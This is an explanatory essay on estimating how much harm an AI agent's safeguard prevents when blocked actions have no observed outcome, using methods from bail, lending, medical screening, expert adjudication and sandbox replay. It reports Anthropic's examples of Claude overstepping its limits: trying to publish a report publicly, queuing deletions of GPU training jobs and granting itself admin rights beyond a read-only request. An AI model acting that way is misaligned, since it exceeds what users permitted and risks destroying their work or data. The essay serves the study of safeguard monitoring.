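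Both measures also describe residual harm, not averted harm. To estimate the harm that moderation averts, a platform would need to know what people would see without it. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), written to comply with European law, rates each risk both without safeguards and with them, but the rating without safeguards is an informed judgment about a situation that nobody has observed. Google says this rating doesn't describe the actual risk on its services, because it launches them with safeguards already in place.

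A company could calculate a similar rate for its agents by sampling allowed actions and checking them for harm, but it would need a far larger sample. At YouTube's 2020 rate, a sample of 10,000 views would include about 17 views of prohibited videos. In the invented example, 20 of the 995,900 allowed actions are harmful, so a sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none.

### What counts are good for

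Counting blocks takes almost no effort and is a good way to check that a safeguard is running. The company in the invented example logs about 137 blocks a day. If its agents are busy and a whole day passes without a block, the safeguard has almost certainly stopped working.

Sudden increases also deserve attention. If blocks are independent, chance alone would move the daily count by about 12 in either direction, so a day with 300 blocks needs an explanation. The cause might be a new rule, a new version of the agent, an agent stuck in a loop, or an outage during which the safeguard refuses everything. In late 2025, for example, a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled the number of mistaken removals. But the count is mainly useful for noticing a rise in false blocks, because they make up most of it. If the safeguard in the invented example began to miss 80 more harmful actions a month, the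 daily count would drop by fewer than three.

A count becomes more useful when the company breaks it down. Trębacz and colleagues monitor which commands the reviewer flags most and how often users override its decisions. If users keep approving a command after the reviewer denies it, the safeguard should probably allow that command.

The log also contains cases to investigate. Anthropic describes three blocks from its own use of Claude Code. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs running on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

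Each of these blocked actions adds one to the count, but the potential harm differed greatly. Deleting the training jobs would have destroyed work immediately, while the excessive permissions would have done damage only if someone had misused them. Anthropic picked these examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often a block prevents something this serious. That would require choosing blocks at random and working out what each action would have done.

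## The missing outcome of a blocked action

A blocked action has no outcome to record in agent logs. Statisticians call data like these selectively labelled, because the safeguard's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Most methods for dealing with this problem come from research on courts, lending and medicine.

### Bail decisions

Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) and illustrated it with bail. The court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them, because a detained defendant has no chance to abscond. The released defendants' behavior can't be used to predict what the detained ones would have done, because the judge released those who looked safer. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the same problem, including medical testing, hiring,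 financial auditing and content moderation.

A company can use its log to test a stricter safeguard than the one it has, but not a more lenient one, because the log doesn't show what blocked actions would have done. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a similar problem from advising a company that made very small loans and was considering a model to improve its loan officers' decisions. He could check the model against repayment records where it would have refused loans the officers had made, but not where it would have made loans they had refused, because there were no repayments to check.

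The gap can be written as an equation. Let H = 1 if an action is harmful if run, let B = 1 if the safeguard blocks it, and let X be everything the log records about it, such as the command and the folder. Then:

P(H=1 | X) = P(H=1 | X, B=0) × P(B=0 | X) + P(H=1 | X, B=1) × P(B=1 | X)

The risk for a given kind of action is the average of the risk among allowed actions and the risk among blocked ones, weighted by how common each is. The log provides data to estimate every term in this average except P(H=1 | X, B=1), the risk among blocked actions. A larger log makes the other estimates more accurate but doesn't help with this one.

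### How agents differ from defendants

Unlike a defendant in jail, a blocked agent can try again, and often does. D'Amour notes that the standard methods assume that the outcome of one case doesn't depend on the decisions in other cases. An agent may write its next command differently after a refusal, which breaks this assumption unless we treat the whole task as one case. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the decision rule hides some outcomes and changes how people behave afterwards.

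Safeguards also change faster than judges do. A company may update its classifier several times a year, so a single log can mix decisions made under different rules. But while nobody can find out how a judge would have decided an old case under different conditions, a company can run a new classifier on old requests and see where the two versions disagree, if it kept the inputs the classifier needs.

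The outcome of a blocked command is also easier to recover than that of a defendant detained before trial. Whether the defendant would have fled depends on a choice they never got to make, while the effect of a deletion depends mostly on the files and settings at the time. If those still exist, someone can sometimes run the command in an isolated copy to see what it would have done.

### Three shortcuts

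The simplest way to fill the gap is to count every block as harmful. In the invented example, this gives the safeguard a precision of 100% and a catch rate of 4,100 / 4,120, or 99.5%, when the true figures are 2.4% and 83%. It also lets the company improve its results by blocking more actions of any kind.

Counting every block as harmless is no better. The catch rate is then zero, and the company would do best to remove the safeguard.

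A more sophisticated approach is to train a model on the allowed actions and use it to predict what the blocked ones would have done. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that such a model estimates the risk among allowed actions, P(H=1 | X, B=0) in our notation, rather than the risk among blocked ones.

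Suppose a safeguard allows a force push only if the user has named the branch, and none of the allowed pushes does any harm. A model trained only on the commands will learn that force pushes are safe, and will assign the same low risk to the blocked ones, which no user asked for. Adding the user's messages to the model's input doesn't fix this, because the log has no example of an unrequested force push that ran.

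Standard corrections for unrepresentative samples assume that every kind of case has some chance of appearing in the sample. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the cases that are easiest to refuse never appear. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so there may be no released murder defendants to learn from.

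Researchers tested the problem on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which calls to investigate and only investigated calls have a known outcome. The tests used the first referral for each of 47,305 children. In a partly artificial version of the data, staff correctly screened out the harmless calls. A model trained only on investigated calls predicted poorly for the others, and this showed only when the test included screened-out calls. A model of agent actions could likewise do well on every allowed action that the company tests it on and still be badly wrong about the blocked ones.

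Retraining doesn't remove the error if the company uses the model as its next safeguard. If the model wrongly blocks some kind of action, its training data will never include the harmless outcomes that would correct it. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) describes updating only on accepted cases as part of the most common approach, and warns that it may lead to worse decisions.

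### What the approver knew

Suppose an agent asks a human approver for permission to tear down a test environment. The approver has allowed the same command 50 times without harm. This time she refuses, because a colleague mentioned over lunch that the sales team is using the environment to demonstrate the product to a customer. The log now contains 50 harmless runs of the command and one refusal. An analyst who compared the refused command with the 50 earlier ones would conclude that the refusal was almost certainly a false block, although the command would have ended the demonstration.

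An approver can also allow an action because of something she knows that the log doesn't record. If she approves a risky deletion because she made a backup that morning, deletions look safer in the log than they are. In both cases the analyst underestimates the harm that blocked actions would have done.

D'Amour calls such unrecorded factors "intangibles". *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of answers when decision-makers know more than the record contains. To get a single answer, it assumes that the record accounts for any relevant difference between cases with outcomes and cases without them, and that every kind of case has some chance of getting either decision.

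Human approvers often violate the first of these assumptions, but they are inconsistent enough that the second may hold. A classifier tends to satisfy the first and violate the second. It decides only from the input it receives, so if the company stores all of that input, the record includes everything relevant to the decision. But if the classifier blocks every unrequested force push, the record contains no similar actions that ran.

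### Contraction

If approvers who handle similar requests differ in strictness, the lenient ones will allow actions that the strict ones would have blocked. Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences in a method called contraction, which compares a model with human decision-makers without guessing missing outcomes.

Here is a hypothetical case, separate from the invented month. Two approvers each receive 1,000 agent requests, assigned at random.

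| | Lenient approver | Strict approver |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requests allowed | 900 | 800 |
| Allowed requests that did harm | 18 | 12 |
| Requests blocked | 100 | 200 |

The company wants to know whether a new classifier would do better than the strict approver if it allowed the same share of requests:

1. Take the 900 requests that the lenient approver allowed. Their outcomes are known, and 18 did harm.
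2. Ask the classifier to rank those 900 by risk.
3. Remove the 100 that it considers riskiest, which leaves 800, as many as the strict approver allowed.
4. Count the harmful actions that remain. Suppose 10 of the 18 were among those removed, leaving 8.
5. Compare this with the strict approver's 12. Per 1,000 requests, the classifier would let through 8 harmful actions, and the strict approver 12.

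These counts are small enough that the difference could be chance, so a real comparison would need many more requests. The method also assumes that the two approvers receive comparable requests, so it fails if the strict one handles all the production work. It assumes, too, that an allowed action has the same outcome whoever allows it, which would not be true if one approver always made a backup first.

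Contraction also assumes that the classifier would block the 100 requests that the lenient approver blocked. The company can check this by running the classifier on them. If the classifier would allow 20 of them, its total could be as high as 28 instead of 8, because nobody knows whether those 20 would have caused harm.

We can also use the approvers' results to estimate how many of the extra blocks were false. With random assignment, each approver should receive about the same number of harmful requests. The strict approver let 6 fewer through, and so must have blocked about 6 more. Of the strict approver's 100 extra blocks, about 94 were therefore false.

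But we learn nothing about the 100 requests that even the lenient approver blocked. Anywhere from none to all of them could have been harmful, so the strict approver's 200 blocks stopped between 6 and 106 harmful actions. If both approvers always block requests to delete a production database, comparing them can't show how much damage the deletions would have done. Contraction therefore works best on borderline requests and worst on the most dangerous ones.

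*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the choice of reviewer as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the outcome only through the decision. It reaches a similar limit, finding that the conditions for an exact answer are too strong to rely on.

Many companies have one classifier instead of a group of approvers. They could compare two versions of it by randomly assigning each task to one of them. Comparing this month's version with last month's is less reliable, because the agent and its work may also have changed.

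### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumptions, we can still find the lowest and highest possible number of harmful actions the safeguard stopped. In the invented example, it blocked 4,100 actions, so the number is between 0 and 4,100. The company can narrow this range by adding assumptions, but each one may be wrong.

Suppose the company knows three more things about the invented month:

- Users later approved 1,000 of the blocked actions, which then ran without harm.
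- A more lenient version of the safeguard, used on a comparable million actions, blocked 2,000 and let 50 harmful ones through.
- The current safeguard made 60 blocks on which the lenient version and a panel of engineers all agreed.

The table adds the assumptions one at a time. The last column also assumes that the company has found all 20 harmful actions that got through.

| Assumption added | Harmful actions blocked | Catch rate |
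|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 to 4,100 | 0% to 99.5% |
| The 1,000 actions that users approved were harmless when blocked | 0 to 3,100 | 0% to 99.4% |
| The two versions faced equally many harmful actions | 30 to 2,030 | 60% to 99.0% |
| The 60 unanimous blocks were of harmful actions | 90 to 2,030 | 82% to 99.0% |

The range of 30 to 2,030 in the third row comes from the lenient version's results. That version let 50 harmful actions through and blocked between 0 and 2,000, so it faced between 50 and 2,050. If the current version faced the same number and missed 20, it blocked between 30 and 2,030.

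The assumption about users' approvals is fairly safe, though the damage may still be undiscovered, or a user may have made a backup before approving. Comparing the two versions is riskier because the work must be similar in both groups and misses must be equally likely to be found. The last assumption fails if the engineers and the safeguard make the same mistake about what is dangerous.

Even with all these assumptions, the precision could be anywhere from 2% to 50%, while the catch rate is at least 82%. The catch rate looks well established only because the company believes it has found every miss. If it overlooked another 100, the lower limit of the catch rate would drop to 43%, assuming the lenient version also had 100 more misses and its other results stayed the same.

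We would expect blocked actions to be at least as dangerous on average as allowed ones, but this assumption barely raises the lower limit on the number of blocked actions that would have caused harm. In the invented example, only 20 of the 995,900 allowed actions are harmful. At that rate, the 4,100 blocked actions would include 0.08 harmful ones. The equivalent assumption is more informative in a bail study where 15% of released defendants absconded, because it implies that at least 15% of the jailed defendants would have done so.

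Comparing two safeguards can require fewer assumptions than measuring either by itself. D'Amour explains that when one system is in use and the other has only been run on past cases, the uncertainty comes from cases that the current system blocks and the new one would allow. If a new version would allow 200 of the 4,100 blocked actions, the company needs to find out only what those 200 would have done, because both versions block the other 3,900.

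### Verification bias

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a screening test. Patients with a positive result usually get a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, but most patients with a negative result don't. Calculating the test's accuracy from only the examined patients produces verification bias. Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients. A scan is abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 prove to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The correction scales each group up to its full size:

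- Abnormal scans: 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 cancers
- Normal scans: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cancers

The scan therefore catches about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. This assumes that within each group, the decision to do a biopsy did not depend on whether the patient had cancer.

Reviewing only blocked actions produces an extreme form of this bias. In the invented example, reviewers would find 100 harmful actions among the blocks and no misses, because they didn't check the allowed actions. The catch rate would appear to be 100%, as it would for a safeguard that caught only one harmful action in a hundred.

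*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that precision, the share of positive results that are correct, remains unbiased if only the test result determines who gets the definitive examination. Reviewing a random sample of blocks can therefore still give a fair estimate of a safeguard's precision, provided the reviewers judge the blocks correctly.

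To estimate the catch rate, the company also has to review some allowed actions, and the corrected estimate is still unreliable when misses are rare. Suppose reviewers correctly judge all 4,100 blocks in the invented example and a random 10,000 of the allowed actions. There is an 82% chance that the sample contains no harmful actions, which leaves the estimated catch rate at 100%. If the sample contains one, the correction scales it up to about 100 misses, and the estimate drops to 50%. No possible estimate from this sample is close to the true rate of 83%.

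Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. A study of a cervical cancer test with 435 participants reported a corrected catch rate of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. In a heart disease study with 32 missed cases, a few more or fewer made little difference to the corrected rate.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980.

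Another error arises when reviewers use different standards for the two groups. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray, and those who tested negative a phone call 7 to 10 days later. But 181 patients with negative results had X-rays anyway. De Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the results and found that a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported, with a reliability below the desired 97%.

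A company would overestimate the catch rate if it had experts judge blocked actions by reading the commands, but counted allowed actions as harmful only when someone reported damage. An expert may consider a deletion harmful when nobody would have missed the files, so the company would be using a broader definition of harm for the blocks than for the misses.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' decisions as outcomes when the experts almost always agree. In their hotline study, they estimated the chance that staff would investigate each call. If the chance was below 5%, they treated the call as harmless and added it to the training data. This improved the model on the partly artificial data but made little difference on the real data, because staff had rarely been that consistent in screening calls out.

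The method depends on experts being right when their judgments are consistent. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a later version in simulations with different assumptions about the experts' shared biases. That version performed best in every case except the one that represented its known failure mode. For agent actions, the experts should be people or systems that judge independently. A single classifier may block the same harmless command a thousand times, so its consistency is not evidence that the command is dangerous.

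Other methods estimate the missing outcomes from the rest of the data. In multiple imputation, which de Groot and colleagues recommend for patients without a definitive examination, a model fills in each missing outcome several times with different plausible values. The variation between the completed datasets shows how much uncertainty the missing outcomes add. But the method assumes that the recorded information explains why the outcomes are missing, and that assumption can't be tested from the data.

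Analysts can check how much their answer depends on the assumption that blocked actions are as harmful as similar allowed ones. Suppose a model trained on allowed actions predicts that 4 of the 4,100 blocked actions in the invented example were harmful. If the blocked actions were 25 times as dangerous as similar allowed ones, the number would be 100. Nothing in the log rules out a factor of 25, so the company would need new evidence, either from experts' judgments of the blocked actions or from letting a random share of them run.

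## Judging whether a blocked action would have caused harm

A company can estimate what its blocked actions would have done by adjudication, in which experts on the systems involved, or a model, judge each action by a fixed procedure. This adds no risk, because nothing runs, and it works on blocks already in the log. But raters make mistakes, and when nearly all the blocked actions would have been harmless, misjudging even a small share of them as harmful can make the estimate of harm several times too high.

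### A panel that estimated prevented injuries

The closest precedent is electronic prescribing software, which warns clinicians when a new drug may interact dangerously with another. If the clinician changes the prescription, nobody finds out whether the original would have injured the patient. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009), in *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts*, studied 279,476 prescriptions that triggered alerts in the first half of 2006. The prescriptions came from 2,321 clinicians who treated outpatients in Massachusetts and used the same commercial system.

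Drug Store News' *Fewer e-prescribing alerts could save lives* (2009) describes a panel of four physicians and three pharmacists who reviewed a sample of 100 common alerts. For each alert, they estimated how likely the drug interaction was to injure a patient, how severe the injury would be and what care it would require. The researchers used these estimates to calculate what the alerts had prevented.

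| Prevented, according to the panel's estimates | Estimate | Interquartile range |
|---|---:|---:|
| All drug injuries | 402 | 133–846 |
| Potentially serious injuries | 49 | 14–130 |
| Significant injuries | 125 | 34–307 |
| Minor injuries | 228 | 85–409 |
| Deaths | 3 | 2–13 |
| Permanent disabilities | 14 | 3–18 |
| Temporary disabilities | 31 | 10–97 |
| Hospital admissions | 39 | 14–100 |
| Emergency department visits | 34 | 6–74 |
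| Office visits | 267 | 105–541 |
| Costs | $402,619 | $141,012–$1,012,386 |

The interquartile range covers only the middle half of the estimates, yet for all injuries its upper end is more than six times its lower end. It also can't account for mistakes the whole panel shared.

Weingart and colleagues calculated that it took 331 alerts to prevent one injury. (They must have counted only some of the alerts, because 402 prevented injuries at 331 alerts each comes to about 133,000 alerts, less than half the number of prescriptions.) Clinicians overrode about 91% of alerts, so they would have accepted about 30 of every 331. An accepted alert is the nearest equivalent to a blocked action, and only about one in 30 prevented an injury. 10% of alerts accounted for 60% of the prevented injuries and 78% of the savings.

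These results depend entirely on the panel's judgment. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review that searched for studies up to the end of 2024, still calls the effect of such software on patients unproven.

The answer also depends on what reviewers are asked. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a test of a newer alert system at two Boston medical centers. Reviewers checked a random sample of alerts against patients' records and found 79.7% clinically valid. An alert can be valid even if the patient would not have been harmed without it.

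### Disagreement and hindsight

Physicians who review hospital deaths must similarly judge whether the patient would have survived with better care. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017) had four physicians rate each of 480 deaths from 0 (not preventable) to 100 (completely preventable). The physicians read summaries that contained no opinions about whether the care was appropriate.

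Four-fifths of the ratings were zero, but the physicians agreed poorly about the rest. The reliability of a single rating was 0.14, where 1 would mean that all the variation in ratings came from differences between cases. Kobewka and colleagues report 0.68 for the average of four ratings, although the standard formula for averaging raters predicts only about 0.39. They used a statistical model to infer which deaths were possibly preventable, and estimated that 8.4% were. Even for these deaths, each physician had a 50% chance of giving a rating in the lowest quarter of the scale.

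Unreliable ratings tend to inflate counts of rare events. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) simulated reviews of hospital deaths and found that a majority vote of three physicians could overestimate the number of preventable deaths by 50–100%, compared with a reliable measure such as one using 50 reviewers per case.

The count also depends on the definition of harm. Kobewka and colleagues classed 31 deaths as possibly preventable, but only 5 were of patients who at least half the reviewers thought would probably have been alive three months later. APSF (2001), the newsletter of a patient-safety foundation, had criticised an earlier study for discounting the deaths of patients who would soon have died anyway, calling the idea "ethically indefensible". A panel judging agent actions has to decide in advance how to treat similar cases, such as whether deleting a folder counts as harm if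 its owner planned to delete it the following week.

Knowing the outcome distorts judgments too. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) gave 191 Dutch doctors written cases with randomly assigned endings. For a patient with abdominal pain, doctors who saw no ending put the chance of a bad outcome at 14.9% on average, while those who read that the patient had done badly put it at 32.4%. The care seemed adequate to 84% of the first group and 44% of the second. The endings made no significant difference in one of the four cases, which described a headache patient who had received excellent care.

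*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* found a similar bias among 62 supervisors of trainee doctors. The supervisors scored diagnostic decisions at 5.25 out of 10 when the case ended badly and 6.26 when it ended well. A blocked action has no outcome, but a rater who knows that a safeguard blocked it may be biased in the same way.

### A procedure for blocked actions

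A sound procedure for adjudicating blocks has seven steps:

1. Choose blocks at random. If a few kinds of action could do most of the damage, review all the blocks of those kinds and a random share of the rest, then weight the results to match the full log.
2. Hide the safeguard's verdict. Mix the blocks with actions that ran, and end each transcript just before the action, because the agent's next message would reveal a refusal. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, also hid the model's identity, the automated scores and the other expert's judgments.
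3. Show raters the state of the system at the time, including the files, backups and permissions, and what the user had asked for. A prediction of the command's effects is a poor substitute, since a wrong one can mislead them.
4. Give every rater the same assumptions. *Clinical and economic impact of medication administration errors among neonates* told its panel to assume that each error reached the patient and happened only once. For agents, the panel could assume that the command runs exactly as written and that nothing else stops it.
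5. Ask for the probability of harm and for its severity if it occurs. Suppose ten commands each have a 10% chance of destroying data. A rater who has to answer yes or no may call all ten harmless, although we would expect one loss.
6. Have at least two raters judge each case independently, and send disagreements to a third. Report how often the first two agreed before anyone discussed the case.
7. Include executed actions whose outcomes are known, without telling the raters which ones they are.

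Raters should also judge separately whether the user authorised the action, as Anthropic does when it grades flagged sessions. Danger and consent are easy to confuse. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, its classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user.

Cases with known outcomes can be used to test whether raters are right as well as consistent. Jones, McGrogan and colleagues (2020), in *User-testing guidelines to improve the safety of intravenous medicines administration*, asked seven clinicians to score the potential severity of errors from 0 to 10, and included 15 errors from the literature whose outcomes were known. The clinicians were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha 0.93), and their average score matched the known severity in 13 of the 15 cases. But they gave one error with a minor outcome an average of 5.7, well into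 the moderate range. Fifteen cases can reveal a badly mistaken panel but are too few to measure a low error rate.

Routine commands make poor test cases because raters clear them too easily. Actions that looked dangerous but ran anyway are better. In Anthropic's March tests, about 8% of harmless actions were flagged by the classifier's first stage and then cleared by its second. A company that records first-stage verdicts could draw many of its test cases from these actions.

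### When almost every block is harmless

Suppose raters review all 4,100 blocked actions in the invented example, 100 of which would have caused harm. The raters recognise 90% of the harmful actions (their sensitivity) and clear 95% of the harmless ones (their specificity). They correctly identify 90 harmful actions but mislabel 200 harmless ones as harmful, so they report 290 harmful actions instead of 100.

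| Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful blocks recognised | Harmless blocks condemned | Harms reported |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 95% | 90 | 200 | 290 |
| 70% | 95% | 70 | 200 | 270 |
| 90% | 99% | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| 90% | 99.75% | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A change of one percentage point in specificity changes the total by 40, while the same change in sensitivity changes it by 1. In the last row, the total is right only because 10 false alarms happen to offset 10 missed harms.

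Asking raters for probabilities has the same problem. If they give the 4,000 harmless blocks an average 5% probability of harm, those probabilities still add up to 200 imaginary harms.

High agreement between raters can hide this error. If two raters with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity make their mistakes independently, they agree on about 90% of the blocks, mostly because both correctly judge the harmless ones to be harmless. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when raters always agree, is only 0.26. A company should report kappa as well as the percentage agreement.

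A third rater helps a lot if the raters' mistakes are independent. The first two disagree on about 400 blocks, and if the third decides those, the reported total falls from 290 to about 126. If all three misunderstand the same commands, the third rater repeats the error and the total stays near 290.

### Correcting for the raters' mistakes

If we know how often raters are wrong, we can correct their total. Let *p* be the share of blocks they call harmful and θ the true share. The raters' positive verdicts include harmful blocks they recognise and harmless ones they wrongly condemn, so:

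p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented example, *p* is 290 / 4,100, or 7.07%. The formula gives (0.0707 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 2.44%, or 100 of the 4,100 blocks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply the same correction to language models used as graders.

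The correction works exactly here because we know the raters' error rates. A company would have to estimate them from cases with known outcomes, and a small mistake in the specificity has a large effect:

| Estimated specificity (true value 95%) | Corrected number of harmful blocks |
|---:|---:|
| 92% | −46 |
| 94% | 52 |
| 95% | 100 |
| 96% | 147 |
| 98% | 236 |

With 200 harmless test cases, the raters would wrongly judge 10 of them harmful on average, but chance could easily make it 4 or 16. The estimated specificity could therefore range from 92% to 98%, and the corrected total from below zero, which is impossible, to 236. With 10,000 harmless test cases, the total would usually fall between about 80 and 120. Errors in the estimated sensitivity matter much less, since estimates from 70% to 100% would give corrected totals from 131 down to 89. Most of the test cases should therefore be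 harmless.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, Youden's J, is small, which means the raters do little better than chance. In the invented example, J is high, at 0.85. The problem there is the small numerator, because the raters call 7.07% of blocks harmful and would call 5% harmful even if none were.

The correction also assumes that raters make mistakes at the same rate on the test cases as on the blocked actions. If they clear 99% of the test cases but only 95% of the harmless blocked actions, the corrected total is 280, which still includes almost all of the error.

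### Human and model graders

Paying experts to judge every block would be expensive, but a company could ask a language model to do it. In several recent studies of agent safety, models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had pairs of annotators label 160 records of agents' work as safe or unsafe. The pairs agreed on 80.0% of the records, and individual annotators agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 78.1% of comparisons. When a pair agreed, the model gave the same label 85.2% of the time.

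Agreement was higher in *LPS-Bench* (2026), which gave its graders specific safety criteria for each case. Two annotators agreed on 210 of 216 records, and the model DeepSeek-R1 matched them on 202 of those 210. The comparison with the model leaves out the six records on which the annotators disagreed, so it doesn't test the model on the hardest cases.

Agreement also depends on the type of question. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators rating agents' tool calls gave identical risk scores, on a four-point scale, 91.5% of the time, but identical helpfulness scores only 49.6% of the time. The model's risk scores were within one point of the human scores in 96.7% of comparisons, though one point is a generous margin on a four-point scale. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) compared a human's and a model's labels for the purpose of agents' steps, such as planning or reasoning, and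 kappa was as low as 0.11 for one category.

A newer or larger model is not necessarily a better grader. *iOSWorld* (2026) had several models judge whether phone agents had completed their tasks, and compared their verdicts with human ones on 128 records. Larger models agreed with people no better than smaller ones, and GPT-5.4 in particular rejected too many successful attempts. A grader with a similar bias about harm would judge harmless blocked actions to be harmful, which is the most damaging kind of mistake when harm is rare.

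None of these agreement rates is enough to correct a count of blocked actions that would have caused harm. *DailySafe* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety judgments on 269 of 300 everyday interactions, or 89.7%. The disagreements could be harms the model missed or harmless interactions it judged harmful, and these errors affect the count very differently. If a model judged 10% of the 4,000 harmless blocked actions in the invented example to be harmful, it would add 400 false harms to the 100 real ones.

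A model is probably best used to grade all the blocks, while experts grade a random sample of them. The company can then use the differences between their grades to correct the model's total. This correction wouldn't remove the experts' own errors, so they should still judge cases with known outcomes. Using a different model from the one that runs the safeguard would also help, because a model may repeat its own mistakes.

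### Anthropic's three prevented incidents

Anthropic presents the three internal blocks described earlier as incidents that auto mode prevented. It says that after each block, Claude either found a safer path or checked with the user. If so, auto mode stopped the action, and the agent didn't do the same damage another way. How much harm the action would have done is less certain, and the answer differs between the three.

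Anthropic's account shows that Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site and that auto mode denied the attempt. To judge the harm, a panel would need to read the report and find out whether it was confidential. Publishing a confidential report would be a serious leak, but publishing one already due for release might do no harm. The panel would also need to know whether the post would have been visible to everyone, whether the company's network would have blocked the upload, and how soon someone would have noticed.

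The attempted mass kill of processes is the strongest candidate for a prevented harm because, by Anthropic's account, the queued deletions would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A panel would need to confirm that Claude had permission to delete those jobs, that someone still wanted them, and that nobody would have cancelled the deletions before they ran.

The severity depends mainly on when the jobs last saved their progress. If jobs running on 300 GPUs had last saved an hour earlier, the company would have lost about 300 GPU-hours of work, plus restart time. If they had last saved a week earlier, it would have lost about 50,000 GPU-hours.

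A panel can confirm that the cloud role was broader than the read-only billing access the user requested by comparing the two. The harm is uncertain because it depends on later misuse. To judge it, the panel would need to know who would have received the role, how long they would have kept it, and whether a routine check would have removed it. It would also need some evidence of how often people or attackers misuse such access. The most defensible rating would probably be a low probability of harm with very high severity.

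## Running blocked actions in an isolated copy

Experts who judge a blocked command have to predict what it would have done. A company can sometimes find out by replaying it, which means running it in a copy of the system where it can't do real damage. Replay gives much better evidence of local effects, such as deleted files, than a prediction does. It can't show how people or outside services would have responded, and a replay of a single action doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

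### How a replay works

A replay has five steps:

1. Save a snapshot of the system just before the action, including files, databases, settings and permissions.
2. Restore the snapshot in an isolated environment with no connection to live services.
3. Run the action exactly as the agent wrote it, with a time limit.
4. Compare the system before and after. Also record attempted network connections and reads of sensitive files, which may change nothing in the copy.
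5. Judge whether these effects would have been harmful, given what the user asked for.

Running a blocked action in an isolated copy can show, for example, that it would have deleted a folder. The last step still needs judgment, because the deletion could have been a disaster or exactly what the user wanted.

The company has to save the snapshot when the safeguard blocks the action, because the files may have changed by the time anyone investigates. A log of commands is not enough. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists six preconditions for replaying a recorded decision, including a record of the permissions and policies that applied and a way to recreate the environment. Its software checks records against most of these preconditions but does not replay decisions, and it has no field yet for recreating the environment.

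Gaps in a snapshot can make a harmful action look harmless. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) replayed 200 recorded episodes in which an agent's code failed partway through a task in a simulated set of apps. All 200 ran again, and 179 passed stricter checks that the database, the sequence of calls and the error matched the original. But the snapshots at first skipped large tables, so they missed changes to shopping carts. The researchers also first labelled seven episodes harmless because the snapshots showed no change, although the agents had written to tables the snapshots didn't cover. They found such faults by testing their method on cases where they knew something had changed, and a company should test its own method the same way.

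A failed replay shouldn't count as evidence that an action was harmless. *ExpGuard* (2026), which describes a method of replaying agents' tasks from restored checkpoints, leaves a case unlabelled if nobody could observe its outcome.

### Local and outside effects

A replay can show which files a command deletes, which database tables it drops and which permissions it changes. It can also show that a command fails, in which case blocking it prevented no immediate harm.

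These local effects make up most of the damage in one collection of incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among those with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. The collection covers only file misuse, so it doesn't show how often agents do damage in other ways, such as by sending emails.

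The harm also depends on whether the user could have recovered the data. Among the incidents where Zhong and colleagues could tell how reversible the damage was, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% caused at least some permanent loss. Investigators can try to restore the files inside the copy, for instance from version control, but they have to check separately for backups kept elsewhere.

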